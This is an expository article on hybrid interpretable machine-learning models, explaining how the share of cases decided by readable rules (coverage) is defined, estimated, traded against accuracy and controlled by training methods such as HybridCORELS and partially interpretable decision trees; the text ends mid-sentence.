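# Transparency as a metric: measuring the share of decisions a partly interpretable system can explain

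## How the share of interpretable decisions is defined and computed

A hybrid model is a prediction system with two parts. One part is simple enough for a person to read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules. The other is a black box, a model such as a random forest or neural network whose route from input to prediction people cannot follow. Each case goes to one part or the other, and researchers measure the whole system's transparency as the share of cases that the readable part decides.

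Two older ways of getting an understandable prediction have drawbacks. A developer can use a readable model for everything, but this lowers accuracy on some tasks. Or the developer can keep the black box and use a separate method to explain each prediction afterwards, but these post-hoc explanations only approximate the black box, and different methods can explain the same prediction differently. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) proposed finding the cases where the black box is "overkill", letting a readable model decide those, and leaving the rest to the black box. Wang compared this to a hospital where a nurse or resident handles textbook symptoms and experienced doctors take the irregular cases.

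### Three rules and a random forest

Some published hybrids are small enough to go through by hand. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give one for the COMPAS dataset, which takes its name from a risk-scoring tool that US courts have used. Their version of the data holds 6,150 records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The system checks three rules in order:

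1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no new offence.
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: predict a new offence.
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: predict no new offence.

Anyone who matches none of the rules goes to a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees.

Suppose two people, aged 41 and 22, each have two prior crimes. The 41-year-old fails rule 1 because of the prior crimes, fails rule 2, and matches rule 3, so the system predicts no new offence without using the forest. The 22-year-old can't match any of the three rules, which all require an age of at least 24, so the forest makes the prediction.

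The three rules are the interpretable component of this system, the part that people can read in full. The gate is the test that decides which part handles a person, and here it checks whether any of the three conditions holds. The covered region is the set of inputs that the gate sends to the interpretable component. Deferral means sending an input to the black box instead. The rules decided 42.7% of the test cases. The system was right in 68.1% of all test cases, counting the predictions of both the rules and the forest.

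The 41-year-old can get a complete reason for the prediction, which is being aged 30 or over with one to three prior crimes. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, call this a sufficient explanation because everyone else who fits that description gets the same prediction, though a matching rule may explain less than it seems to. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) point out in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* that the readable part also determines which cases are deferred to the forest, so the 22-year-old can see why no rule applied, but not how the forest reached its prediction.

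Rules suit this job because one set of conditions can serve as both gate and predictor. Other readable models can also serve both purposes. Schwartz and colleagues use a decision tree whose leaves are each labeled yes, no, or defer. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, build one of their two hybrids around a linear model that computes a weighted sum of a few features. Thresholds on such a sum can act as the gate.

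### The definition and its names

Coverage is the share of inputs that fall in the covered region. Wang, who first posted the idea in 2018, defined it on a dataset as the number of cases the interpretable component handles divided by the total number of cases. Wang called this ratio the transparency of the hybrid model and presented it as a new metric. Wang and Lin kept the definition and described it as "how often a prediction is interpretable".

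This count does not depend on whether the predictions are right, so computing it doesn't require knowing the outcomes. A court could calculate the coverage of the COMPAS rules as soon as it had the defendants' ages and records, but it would have to wait two years to measure accuracy.

A dataset is only a sample, though, and the people who run a system mostly care about the cases still to come. Ferry and colleagues therefore define the same quantity as a probability. If Ω is the covered region and x is an input drawn at random from the population, then

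C = P(x ∈ Ω),

the chance that the next case will land in the covered region.

Both versions run from 0 to 1. At 0, the gate defers every case and the hybrid behaves exactly like its black box. At 1, the interpretable component decides every case and the system is a fully interpretable model. However, coverage of 1 on a dataset means only that no case in that dataset reached the black box. The system may still contain a black box that will decide some later case.

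No one can match two of the COMPAS rules at once, so their coverage is the sum of the three rules' shares. When rules overlap, that sum is too large, and each case that matches at least one rule should be counted once. The number of rules is a poor guide to coverage, since a hybrid with three rules can have the same coverage as one with two hundred. Frost and colleagues show a three-rule list for mammograms, with conditions on the shape and margin of a mass, that covers 63% of the test cases, well above the 42.7% that three rules cover in the COMPAS example. Wang measured the simplicity of the interpretable component separately, by its number of rules.

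Papers use different names for this share. Wang, Wang and Lin, and Ferry and colleagues all call it transparency, while Frost and colleagues call it coverage. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, use "interpretability coverage" for the share within one group of people, and note that over the whole dataset it equals transparency. Schwartz and colleagues instead report the "uncoverage", the share of inputs that the system defers. The COMPAS example has an uncoverage of 57.3%. Coverage is the more neutral word because it leaves open how much transparency the share amounts to.

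Coverage depends on how a system works inside, not just on its predictions. Ferry and colleagues draw four toy hybrids that give identical predictions on every input but have different covered regions. The same could happen with the COMPAS rules. Suppose the forest alone would predict no new offence for everyone aged 30 or over with no prior crimes. Deleting rule 1 would then change no predictions, but coverage would drop by the share of people who match that rule. An outside auditor who can only submit cases and collect predictions therefore cannot compute coverage. The operator has to disclose the gate or keep a log of which part handled each case.

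### What coverage costs in accuracy

Adding an interpretable component to an existing black box can only change the predictions on covered cases. That makes the effect on accuracy simple to work out. Write C for coverage and r for the error rate of the interpretable component on the covered region. Write b for the error rate that the black box would have on that same region, and d for the black box's error rate on the deferred cases. The black box on its own has an error rate of

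C × b + (1 − C) × d,

and the hybrid has an error rate of

C × r + (1 − C) × d.

Ferry and colleagues split the error of a hybrid in this way in the proof of their main theorem, and Wang's training objective likewise adds up the errors of the rules and the errors of the black box on whatever the rules leave over. Subtracting one line from the other removes the term for the deferred cases:

change in error = C × (r − b).

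Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, of which the rules cover 600.

| | Cases | Errors if the rules decide | Errors if the black box decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered region | 600 | 36 | 30 |
| Deferred cases | 400 | – | 70 |

The black box alone makes 100 errors, for an accuracy of 90.0%, while the hybrid makes 36 + 70 = 106 errors, for an accuracy of 89.4%. The rules cover 60% of decisions, and their error rate on those decisions is 6%, compared with 5% for the black box. The formula gives a loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points, which matches the difference in accuracy.

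The 70 errors on the deferred cases do not affect the loss of accuracy. If the black box made 170 errors there, both systems would be much less accurate, but the gap between them would still be 0.6 points. Coverage alone does not determine the loss either. Rules that cover only 200 cases, with an error rate three points above the black box's, would also lower accuracy by 0.6 points, with a third of the coverage.

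The only fair comparison is between r and b on the same region. In the example, the rules are right on 94% of the 600 cases they cover, and the black box would be right on 95% of them. Comparing the rules' 94% with the black box's 90% accuracy on all cases makes the rules look like the better model, because the covered cases are easier.

A small change in accuracy can also hide a larger number of changed predictions, because the rules' 36 errors and the black box's 30 errors need not involve the same people. Suppose both models are wrong about the same 16 people. The rules are then wrong about 20 people the black box would get right, and right about 14 people it would get wrong. If the prediction is yes-or-no, 34 people receive a different answer under the hybrid, although the total number of errors rises by only six.

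The hybrid is as accurate as its black box if r equals b, and more accurate if r is below b. If the rules had made 28 errors on their 600 cases, the hybrid would have made 98 errors in total, for an accuracy of 90.2%. Free coverage is the largest coverage a hybrid can reach without being less accurate than its black box alone, and the amount depends on the dataset.

The same calculation works for each extra rule. Suppose a developer adds a rule to the original list that takes over another 100 cases and makes 15 errors on them, where the black box would make 10. Coverage rises from 60% to 70%, and accuracy falls from 89.4% to 88.9%. Moving the first 600 cases to rules lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and moving the next 100 lowered it by another 0.5, as expected if the rules take the easy cases first. Plotting the best accuracy obtainable at each level of coverage gives the accuracy–coverage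 frontier, which researchers use to compare hybrids.

All of this assumes that both systems use the same black box. Some training methods fit the interpretable component first and then train the black box with extra weight on the deferred cases. In that case d also changes, and the formula needs a second term, (1 − C) times the change in d. Ferry and colleagues trained their COMPAS example this way and report that it does better on new cases than a standalone black box. The improvement could come from the rules, the reweighted forest, or both.

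### Estimating coverage from data

Ferry and colleagues note that, because nobody knows the full distribution of future cases, the only practical way to estimate coverage is to count how many available cases fall in the covered region. Those cases should be held out from training, because a training method chooses its rules partly for how many training cases they cover, and some of that coverage may be due to chance. The resulting overestimate seems small in practice. Across their three datasets, Ferry and colleagues found coverage on test data very close to coverage on training data, with little variation between random splits.

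A held-out case is either covered or not, so the usual formula for a proportion applies. With n independent cases, a 95% interval is approximately

C ± 1.96 × √(C × (1 − C) / n).

If the 1,000 cases in the invented example are held-out cases, the margin of error is 3 points, so the true coverage plausibly lies between 57% and 63%. For the COMPAS example, a test set of one fifth of the 6,150 records has 1,230 cases, and the margin of error around 42.7% is about 2.8 points. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases.

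The accuracy loss is harder to estimate because it is small compared with the noise. With the 34 changed predictions from above, 20 for the worse and 14 for the better, the 95% interval around the 0.6-point loss extends about 1.1 points either way, so it includes zero. A thousand cases are therefore enough to show that coverage is roughly 60%, but too few to tell whether achieving it reduced accuracy.

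Training data alone can provide a guarantee, but only with a very large number of cases. Frost and colleagues prove a bound on how far training coverage can be from true coverage, whichever list of rules the search returns. For a list of three rules from 230 candidates, with coverage of at least 40%, a tolerance of 3 points and 95% confidence, their formula requires about three million cases. The number is this large partly because the bound also applies to the estimated error rate on covered cases, and worst-case bounds of this kind tend to be very loose. Counting on held-out data requires far fewer cases because the rules are already final when the counting starts.

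An interval computed from one test set applies only to the model tested. If the developer retrains on a different part of the data, the rules and their coverage may change. Frost and colleagues repeated their experiments over ten random splits. On a heart dataset with 270 records, coverage averaged 12.4% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. On a bank dataset with 41,188 records, it averaged 99.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. For small datasets, a single coverage figure is therefore a poor guide to the coverage the same method would produce if trained again.

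More data shrinks all of these errors, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. If the mix of cases changes, coverage changes too, even if the model stays the same. The three COMPAS rules cannot cover anyone under 24, whatever their record, so their coverage would be lower in a court with younger defendants. Total coverage is the average of each group's coverage, weighted by group size. Suppose a model covers 90% of older defendants and 30% of younger ones. Its total coverage is 60% if the two groups are equally large, but 48% if only three defendants in ten are older. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured coverage separately by age, gender and race on three standard real-world datasets and found substantial differences between groups.

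A coverage figure therefore depends on both the model and the population. The 42.7% describes three rules and a forest applied to people like those in the Broward County records, and anyone using the system in another county would have to recompute it. The loss of accuracy can change too, because r and b are averages over the covered cases, and the mix of those cases may differ.

### Rejecting a case or passing it to a person

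The idea of splitting cases this way is much older than hybrid models. C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may refuse to answer in 1970, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed. These systems combine a predictor with a rejector, which holds a case back when the predictor is too likely to be wrong about it. That can happen because the case is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. In the classic formulation, an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a fixed penalty below 0.5, so rejecting a case lowers the expected penalty when the chance of an error is greater than the rejection penalty.

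Research on learning to defer adds someone, usually a human expert, to take over the difficult cases. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the error of such a system as the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the rest. Replacing the classifier with a rule list and the expert with a random forest gives the hybrid's error rate from above. Similarly, in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), learning to defer reduces to learning to reject when the expert's term is removed.

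Deferral to an expert uses the same arithmetic, but its purpose is to reduce errors. In Mou and colleagues' analysis, the best possible gate passes a case on whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The designer of a hybrid model may prefer to keep a case with the rules even if the black box is slightly more likely to be right, because a readable decision also has value. In the invented example, the designer accepts six extra errors in exchange for 600 readable decisions, a trade that would make no sense if the only aim were to reduce errors.

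In learning to defer, the gate can be a neural network, since nobody needs to read it. Schwartz and colleagues say this is the main difference from their own work, where both the model and the deferral rule must be interpretable. Frost and colleagues allow deferral only through a readable decision list, and call that restriction a major challenge.

The term "coverage" can mislead because research on deferring to experts uses it differently. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), a paper on deferring to several experts, reports coverage as the share of cases that the system does not defer. The classifier that handles those cases can be opaque, so 90% coverage in that literature does not measure how many decisions a person could read.

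The two lines of work may eventually be combined. Wang and Lin suggest training a model on a person's past decisions, using it as the black box, and then building an interpretable assistant that takes over part of the work. But people are less consistent than software. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a human replaced the black box, b would change during the day, and so would the accuracy lost at the same coverage.

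## How training methods set the share, and how reliably

Developers of hybrid models often can't choose the coverage directly. They set a penalty for every case that goes to the black box, run a search for good rules, and then count the cases those rules cover. The resulting coverage can be far from what the developer wanted, and some searches return a different coverage each time they run. Some newer methods let developers set a minimum coverage instead.

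### A shared objective

Ferry and colleagues write the general goal of hybrid training as a sum to minimize:

error rate + λ × size + β × (1 − C).

The error rate is the whole hybrid's error rate on the training data. Size measures how much there is to read in the interpretable component. C is the coverage, so 1 − C is the share of deferred cases. The developer chooses the two penalties, λ and β. Wang had written the last term as a reward for covered cases, which is equivalent because the two versions differ only by a constant.

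β works as a price. At β = 0.03, covering another 100 cases is worth up to three extra errors. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, the rules covered 600 of them and raised the number of errors from 100 to 106. Suppose there are three rules and λ is 0.001. The black box alone scores 0.100 + 0.030 = 0.130. The hybrid scores 0.106 + 0.003 + 0.012 = 0.121, so the search prefers the hybrid. The extra rule from that example, which covers 100 more cases and adds five errors, would raise the score by 0.005 + 0.001 − 0.003 = 0.003, so the search leaves it out.

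If these were the only options, any β between 0.015 and 0.06 would give 60% coverage, and anything above 0.06 would give 70%. The developer can't know these cut-offs before running the search, because they depend on how many errors each rule makes on this data. In practice, people try many values of β and look at the results.

The size term also needs a definition, which varies by method. Wang counts rules, while Wang and Lin count the conditions inside the rules. Without a penalty on conditions, the search finds long rules that match very few training cases and predict them almost perfectly, but do worse on new ones. Methods based on decision trees count leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer.

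### Which part to train first

Most methods start with a finished black box and fit the interpretable component around it. They need only the black box's predictions on the training cases, so a company could add rules to a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the model's workings secret. The search for rules can also place them where the black box makes mistakes, to correct it.

Ferry and colleagues introduced the reverse order, training the rules first, and used it for the COMPAS example. When few cases are deferred, a black box trained on them alone can easily overfit. Their method therefore trains it on all the cases, giving each deferred case a weight of e^α and each covered case a weight of 1. At α = 0 all cases count equally. At α = 1 a mistake on a deferred case counts 2.72 times as much as a mistake on a covered one, and at α = 2 it counts 7.39 times as much.

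If the rules cover 95% of the data, the deferred 5% carries about 12.5% of the total weight at α = 1, 28% at α = 2, and almost all of it at α = 10. In the experiments, α values of 1 and 2 most often improved the black box on deferred test cases. Stronger specialization sometimes hurt performance at very high coverage, as expected from the overfitting argument.

Training the rules first also has a disadvantage, because the rules fix the split before the black box exists and so can't correct its mistakes. In principle, a developer could avoid this by training both parts together. Ferry and colleagues leave that for future work because it would require combining both models in a single optimization problem, and the method would then no longer work with whatever black box a developer has.

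### Hybrid Rule Sets

Wang's method, Hybrid Rule Sets, starts with a trained black box and adds a positive set of rules that predict yes and a negative set that predict no. The system checks the positive rules first, then the negative rules, and sends cases that match neither to the black box. In one of Wang's examples, the positive set for heart disease has two rules, one of which covers patients under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178. The negative set has one rule, which covers patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of type 4.

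A standard pattern-mining algorithm first collects candidate rules, which are combinations of feature values that occur often enough in the data. It discards rare combinations because a rule that matches only a handful of cases can't offset its own size penalty. Even so, the number of possible rule sets doubles with each additional candidate, so there are too many to check them all.

The search therefore starts with no rules at all and makes one small change at a time. About a third of the changes remove a rule, which makes the model shorter. Another third add a rule, which tends to raise coverage. The rest begin with a random training case that the current hybrid gets wrong:

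1. If the black box decided the case, the search adds a rule that gives the right answer.
2. If a positive rule wrongly caught the case, the search removes that rule.
3. If a negative rule wrongly caught it, the search either removes that rule or adds a positive rule, which takes precedence.

The search always accepts a change that lowers the objective. It accepts a change that raises the objective with probability exp(−increase / temperature), and the temperature falls as the search goes on. A change that raises the objective by 0.01 has a 90% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 0.1, but less than a 1% chance at 0.002. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search move on from a model when any single change would raise the objective but a better model is several changes away.

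Wang also derives limits that narrow the search. The simplest relies on the fact that no part of the objective can be negative. If the lowest objective value so far is 0.13 and each rule adds 0.01, a model with more than 13 rules can't improve on it, whatever its accuracy and coverage. Whenever the current model exceeds this limit, the search removes a rule.

These limits save time but don't guarantee that the search finds the best model. Even with the same data and penalties, a different sequence of random changes can produce a different set of rules with different coverage.

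### Linear models with a zone of doubt

Wang and Lin's linear version avoids random search. It compares a weighted sum of features with two thresholds. The decision is yes if the sum is at or above the upper threshold and no if it is at or below the lower one. The black box handles everything in between.

Training has to choose the weights and both thresholds at once. If the black box would output yes for a case, the hybrid also outputs yes unless the score is below the lower threshold, so only that threshold affects the decision. If the black box would output no, only the upper threshold matters, because the hybrid outputs yes only when the score is above it. The training method sorts cases by the black box's output and penalizes scores on the wrong side of the relevant threshold.

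In this method, Wang and Lin change the coverage term of the shared objective to penalize the gap between the thresholds rather than the number of cases inside it. That number changes in jumps as a threshold moves past cases, which makes it hard to optimize. Penalizing the gap and using a smoother measure of error make the problem convex. A convex problem has no local optimum worse than the global one, so a standard gradient method will reach the best value of the objective from any starting point.

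The gap is only a stand-in for coverage, though. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the black box gets most of the cases if most scores are close to zero, but very few if most are above 3 or below −3. So the developer still has to vary the penalty and count the covered cases afterwards. Coverage is certain in advance only when the gap closes completely and the linear model decides every case.

*Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (Rafique, Wang and Lin, 2019) extends the idea to more than two classes. The method fits one linear model per class and assigns a case to a class only if that class's score exceeds every other score by a margin set for the class. Suppose three possible diagnoses score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 for a patient. The first leads by 0.7, so the linear models make the diagnosis if the required margin is 0.5, but the case goes to the black box if it is 1.0. The objective adds a penalty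 on the sum of the margins and is again convex. Hybrid Rule Sets handle only yes-or-no questions, whereas Rafique and colleagues applied their method to a dataset with seven types of forest cover.

### One list with many stopping points

With the methods above, a developer has to train many models to compare several levels of coverage. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) presents a method that gets several levels from a single training run. Its Companion Rule List is an ordered list of rules, and the black box can take over after any of them. Stopping after the first rule gives low coverage, and each further rule adds more.

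In their customer credit example, the first rule covers 40% of the cases and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. The first two rules cover 70% and lower it by 0.3 points. The whole list covers every case and lowers it by 2.8 points. Someone looking at these figures would probably stop after the second rule, since covering the last 30% of the cases accounts for nearly all of the loss.

Pan and colleagues leave this choice to the system's users, who can decide differently for each case. The coverage of a working system therefore depends partly on its users' choices.

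Nobody knows in advance at what coverage users will stop, so the training objective rewards accuracy at every level. It is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, minus a penalty for the length of the list. In the credit example, accuracy averages 0.1 points below the black box's over the first 40% of coverage, 0.25 points below over the next 30%, and 1.55 points below over the last 30%. The area under the curve is therefore 0.58 points less than it would be if accuracy equaled the black box's at every level. A list that did slightly worse at 70% coverage but much better at 100% could score higher, even if no user went beyond 70%.

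To make the curve continuous, Pan and colleagues use a random choice to define coverage levels that fall between two rules. At 55% coverage in the credit example, each case that matches the second rule would have an even chance of going to that rule or to the black box. The random choice serves to define the area, and a real system that worked this way would treat identical applicants differently.

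The search resembles Wang's. It begins with three rules and repeatedly adds a rule, removes one, swaps the positions of two, or replaces one with a new candidate. In the experiments it ran for 50,000 steps. Training an ordinary rule list and attaching the black box afterwards would be simpler, but the list would then be built without regard to where the black box performs well or poorly.

### Exact search with a minimum coverage

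HybridCORELS, a method from Ferry and colleagues, lets the developer set a minimum coverage, such as 70% of the training cases, and then searches for the best list of rules that meets it.

It builds on CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. CORELS starts with an empty list and builds longer lists by adding one rule at a time. Checking every combination would take far too long, so for each list the algorithm works out the best score that any extension could achieve. If that score is worse than the score of the best complete list found so far, it discards the list and all its extensions.

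Suppose a list's score is its error rate on 1,000 cases plus 0.01 per rule, and the best list so far scores 0.110. The algorithm reaches a list whose two rules already misclassify 90 cases. Among the remaining cases, at least five errors are unavoidable because some people have identical features but different outcomes. Any extension of this list has at least three rules, so its score is at least 0.090 + 0.005 + 0.030 = 0.125. The algorithm can therefore skip every extension, possibly millions of them, without missing the best list.

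Enforcing the minimum coverage requires only a small change to the algorithm, which explores as before but accepts a list as the new best only if the list covers enough cases. Ferry and colleagues also keep a tiny deferral penalty to break ties. With 1,000 cases the penalty is at most 0.0005, so deferring every case would count as at most half an error. The search therefore picks the list with more coverage when two lists have the same errors and length, but it never gives up accuracy for coverage.

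HybridCORELS has two versions, one for each training order. If the black box is trained first, the search for rules uses its actual errors on the deferred cases. Extra rules can improve the result by correcting those errors, so coverage may end up above the minimum. If the rules are trained first, the black box's errors aren't known yet, so the search counts only the unavoidable ones. An additional rule then can't reduce the error count and always adds to the length penalty, so the search adds rules only until coverage reaches the minimum.

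*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, credits HybridCORELS with explicit control over coverage and "a certificate of optimality for the interpretable component", a description that fits both versions. The certificate shows only that the list is the best one on the training data that the algorithm can build from the candidate rules, of which there were 230 for COMPAS and 300 for the other two datasets. When the rules come first, the certificate extends to the whole hybrid only if the black box turns out as good as the search assumed. Ferry and colleagues also capped each search at an hour of computing time, and a search that hits such a cap before finishing produces a good list but no proof that it is the best.

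### Trees that can defer

Schwartz and colleagues added decision trees to this family in 2026. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case until it reaches a leaf. In a normal tree, each leaf predicts the most common label among the training cases that reach it, but in their trees a leaf can also defer.

A leaf should defer to the black box when the black box's errors plus the deferral penalties total less than the leaf's own errors. Suppose 100 training cases reach a leaf. The most common label is wrong for 12 of them, and the black box is wrong for 5. If the penalty is 0.05 per deferred case, deferring gives a total of 5 (errors) + 5 (penalties) = 10, which is less than 12, so the leaf defers. If the penalty is 0.10, the total is 5 + 10 = 15, so the leaf keeps its own prediction. The switch happens at 0.07 because deferring prevents seven errors per 100 cases.

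CART-and-convert, the simplest of the three methods, grows a tree with the standard CART algorithm and then applies this test to each leaf. The calculation is very quick because the leaves don't affect one another. If a developer sets a hard limit on the share of deferred cases, the leaves are no longer independent, because deferring one reduces the room for others. Choosing the set of leaves that prevents the most errors within the limit is a knapsack problem. Such problems can be very hard in general, but a readable tree has few leaves, so standard software can solve this one exactly.

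CART grows the tree without using the black box, picking questions that separate the yes cases from the no cases as cleanly as possible. Schwartz and colleagues' second method, PI-CART, changes the measure of a good question so that a group with mixed labels also counts as good if the black box can separate those labels well enough to justify the deferral penalty. To test this, they compare how often the black box predicts yes for true yes cases and for true no cases. If the rates in a group are 80% and 30%, the difference is 0.5, so the option to defer affects the measure for any penalty below 0.5.

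This should help when the black box is reliable for some people and poor for others. Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one feature shows whether the black box is reliable but is unrelated to the label. CART gains nothing by splitting on that feature, while PI-CART does, and it can then defer only where the black box is reliable. On real datasets the methods reached similar accuracy. A theorem in the same paper limits how much any other way of growing the tree could gain over CART-and-convert when the black box is about equally accurate everywhere.

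The third method, PI-Branches, searches for the best tree, using the same test to score each leaf. Like HybridCORELS, it discards options that can't beat the best one found. It needs yes-or-no features and a lot of memory. It ran out of memory on the two largest of 20 datasets, which have 8,124 and 10,459 records. On 13 of the other 18, it proved that its tree was optimal at all 20 penalties tried.

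### A penalty or a hard limit

Every model that is optimal for some deferral penalty is also optimal for a hard limit set at that model's coverage. But some models that are optimal for a hard limit are not optimal for any penalty, as Schwartz and colleagues show with a dataset of seven cases.

In their example, the tree is allowed only one split, which divides the cases into a group of three and a group of four. The most common label is wrong for one case in the first group and two in the second. The black box is always right. Four options are worth considering, and the last column gives the number of errors plus a penalty of β for each deferred case.

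| Option | Deferred cases | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict for both groups | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defer the group of three | 3 | 2 | 2 + 3β |
| Defer the group of four | 4 | 1 | 1 + 4β |
| Defer both groups | 7 | 0 | 7β |

Deferring the group of three gives a lower total loss than deferring nothing only if β is below 1/3, and a lower total loss than deferring the group of four only if β is above 1. No β satisfies both conditions, so no penalty leads to this option. It is still the right choice for anyone who can defer at most three cases. A hard limit of three would result in two errors. With a penalty, the only option within that limit is to defer nothing, which results in three errors and lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

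The table also shows that coverage can change abruptly. When β is below 1/3, the tree defers every case. Between 1/3 and 1/2 it covers three of the seven cases, and above 1/2 it covers all of them. Covering four of the seven is possible, but adjusting β more finely won't achieve it.

Schwartz and colleagues found this example by searching all datasets of seven cases with two yes-or-no features for the one with the largest loss. They then extended it to larger datasets with 4k − 1 cases, where the loss is (k − 1) / (4k − 1). For k = 10, there are 39 cases, and the hard limit gives 10 errors while the penalty gives 19, a loss of 23 percentage points. The loss approaches 25 points as k grows.

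The penalty seems to work much better on real data. Schwartz and colleagues compared it with the exact knapsack solution on 13 datasets, using trees with two to six levels of questions. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the knapsack solution was more accurate on held-out data by 0.09 to 0.27 points. The gap tended to shrink for deeper trees, which makes sense because more leaves allow smaller steps in coverage. The authors conclude that a penalty is a reasonable choice when solving the exact problem would take too long.

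That average concerns accuracy, and a developer who needs a particular coverage may still have trouble getting it. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, Schwartz and colleagues looked for the most accurate tree with training coverage of at least 25%, then 50%, then 75%. All three searches led to a tree that covered 79.4% of the held-out cases, because none of the 20 penalties had produced a tree closer to the lower targets. Extra coverage is welcome if it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the developer had no tree with lower coverage to compare.

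### Running the same training again

Ferry and colleagues tested how well a developer can control the two methods that use random search. For Hybrid Rule Sets, they tried 20 values of β, with the largest about 10,000 times the smallest, and repeated training with different random seeds. Raising β did not reliably raise coverage, because results varied so much between runs. On Adult Income, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, coverage jumped from 0 to 0.5 when β was around 0.01.

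These are separate problems. The variation between runs comes from the random search, and a longer or exact search could remove it. A jump can happen without any randomness, as the seven-case example shows, so a better search for the same objective might still produce one. A hard limit addresses the jump.

Companion Rule Lists did somewhat better because each run offers several levels of coverage, but the levels still depended on the seed. Ferry and colleagues trained ten lists on COMPAS. In half of the runs, a user who wanted coverage of at least 0.5 would have had to accept about 0.75, the first stopping point above 0.5. On Adult Income, a user who wanted at least 0.25 would have had to accept 0.5 in half of the runs.

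Overshooting from 0.5 to 0.75 can lower accuracy, since the additional cases are usually harder for simple rules. But coverage is easy to compute, so a developer could train ten lists and keep one with a stopping point near the target. On COMPAS, half of the lists would have qualified, or at least come closer than 0.75. The experiment shows that a single run is unreliable, and that reaching a target takes extra computing and some selection among the results. The developers of a competing method ran the experiment, but the random search they criticize is a documented part of both algorithms.

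The version of HybridCORELS that trains the rules first was tested with minimum coverages of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. On all three datasets, coverage on the training data was very close to the minimum and barely changed across five random splits. This is expected because that version stops adding rules once it reaches the minimum. The result is weaker evidence about the version that starts from a finished black box, where there can be reasons to exceed the minimum.

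The guarantee applies only to the training data. Test coverage stayed close to the guaranteed level but can fall slightly below it. With a margin of error of nearly three points on COMPAS, a list that covers just over half of the training cases could easily cover 48% of the test cases. The shortfall can be larger on small datasets. When Schwartz and colleagues required trees to have at least 25% coverage in training on a heart disease dataset, the tree from PI-Branches covered 20.4% of the 54 held-out records, a shortfall well within chance for so few cases. A developer who has to meet a minimum on future cases therefore needs to set a higher minimum during training, with a larger margin for smaller datasets.

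## What has been proved about coverage and accuracy

A developer can measure a hybrid's coverage and accuracy on held-out cases once it is built. Before then, theory could help predict how much coverage a problem allows or bound how far a fast training method can fall short of the best possible model. Three published theorems partly do this. One concerns how well a hybrid's performance in training carries over to new cases. The other two bound how much worse a fast method can do than the best list of rules or the best tree.

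### Why a hybrid might need less data

Ferry and colleagues motivate their theorem with a toy problem. The inputs are points in a 6-by-6 grid of squares, and a complex model can give each of the 36 squares either of two labels, so there are 2^36 such models, about 69 billion. Suppose a simple model takes over the 16 squares in the middle and gives a single label to each block of four. The complex model still labels the other 20 squares individually, so the hybrid has 24 independent labels instead of 36. That leaves 2^24 possible models, about 17 million.

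With fewer possible models there is less room for overfitting. A standard result in learning theory makes this precise. Suppose a class of |H| models contains one that is always right, and a learner picks any model that makes no errors on M training cases. The chance that the chosen model's true error rate is above ε is then at most

|H| × e^(−εM).

A model with a true error rate above ε gets all of M random cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)^M ≤ e^(−εM). If there are |H| models, the probability that at least one such model gets all M cases right is at most |H|e^(−εM). By this bound, a learner needs 559 cases for the full grid and 393 for the hybrid to have 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%.

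The saving is possible only if the labels in the middle come in blocks. Otherwise, no hybrid of this form is always right.

### The generalization bound and its sweet spot

The theorem itself extends the standard result to models with two parts. Let |Hs| be the number of simple models, |Hc| the (much larger) number of complex ones, M the number of training cases and C the coverage. Assume that some hybrid makes no errors at all, that the covered region is known in advance, and that the learner finds a hybrid with no training errors. The chance that its true error rate is above ε is then at most

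|Hc| × (C + (1 − C)e^(−ε))^M + |Hs| × (1 − C + Ce^(−ε))^M − (|Hc| − 1)C^M − (|Hs| − 1)(1 − C)^M.

The last two terms are negligible unless C is very close to 0 or 1.

The proof starts from the fact that a hybrid's error rate is an average of its two parts' error rates. If the average is above ε, at least one part must have an error rate above ε on its own region. If m of the M training cases fall in the covered region, they test the simple model and the other M − m test the complex one, so the standard result applies to each part with its own number of cases. Since m is random, the proof averages over its possible values, which produces the first two terms. If all M cases fall in one region, the other part is untested, and the proof treats failure as certain.

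The bound is tightest at an intermediate coverage because the two parts compete for data. Raising C leaves fewer cases to test the complex model, so the first term grows while the second shrinks. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with simple models that are decision trees with three levels of questions about 200 yes-or-no features. There are about 3.1 × 10^18 of them. Putting that number into the formula, with a tolerance ε of 5%, gives these results:

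| Training cases | Size of complex class relative to simple class | Coverage where the bound is tightest | Coverage where the bound is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | a million times | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| 6,000 | a million times | 48% | 16% to 80% |
| 3,000 | a trillion times | 41% | 31% to 51% |

More data raises the best coverage and widens the acceptable range. A larger complex class lowers the best coverage, because the black box needs more of the cases to avoid overfitting. For a fixed tolerance, the tightest point is approximately

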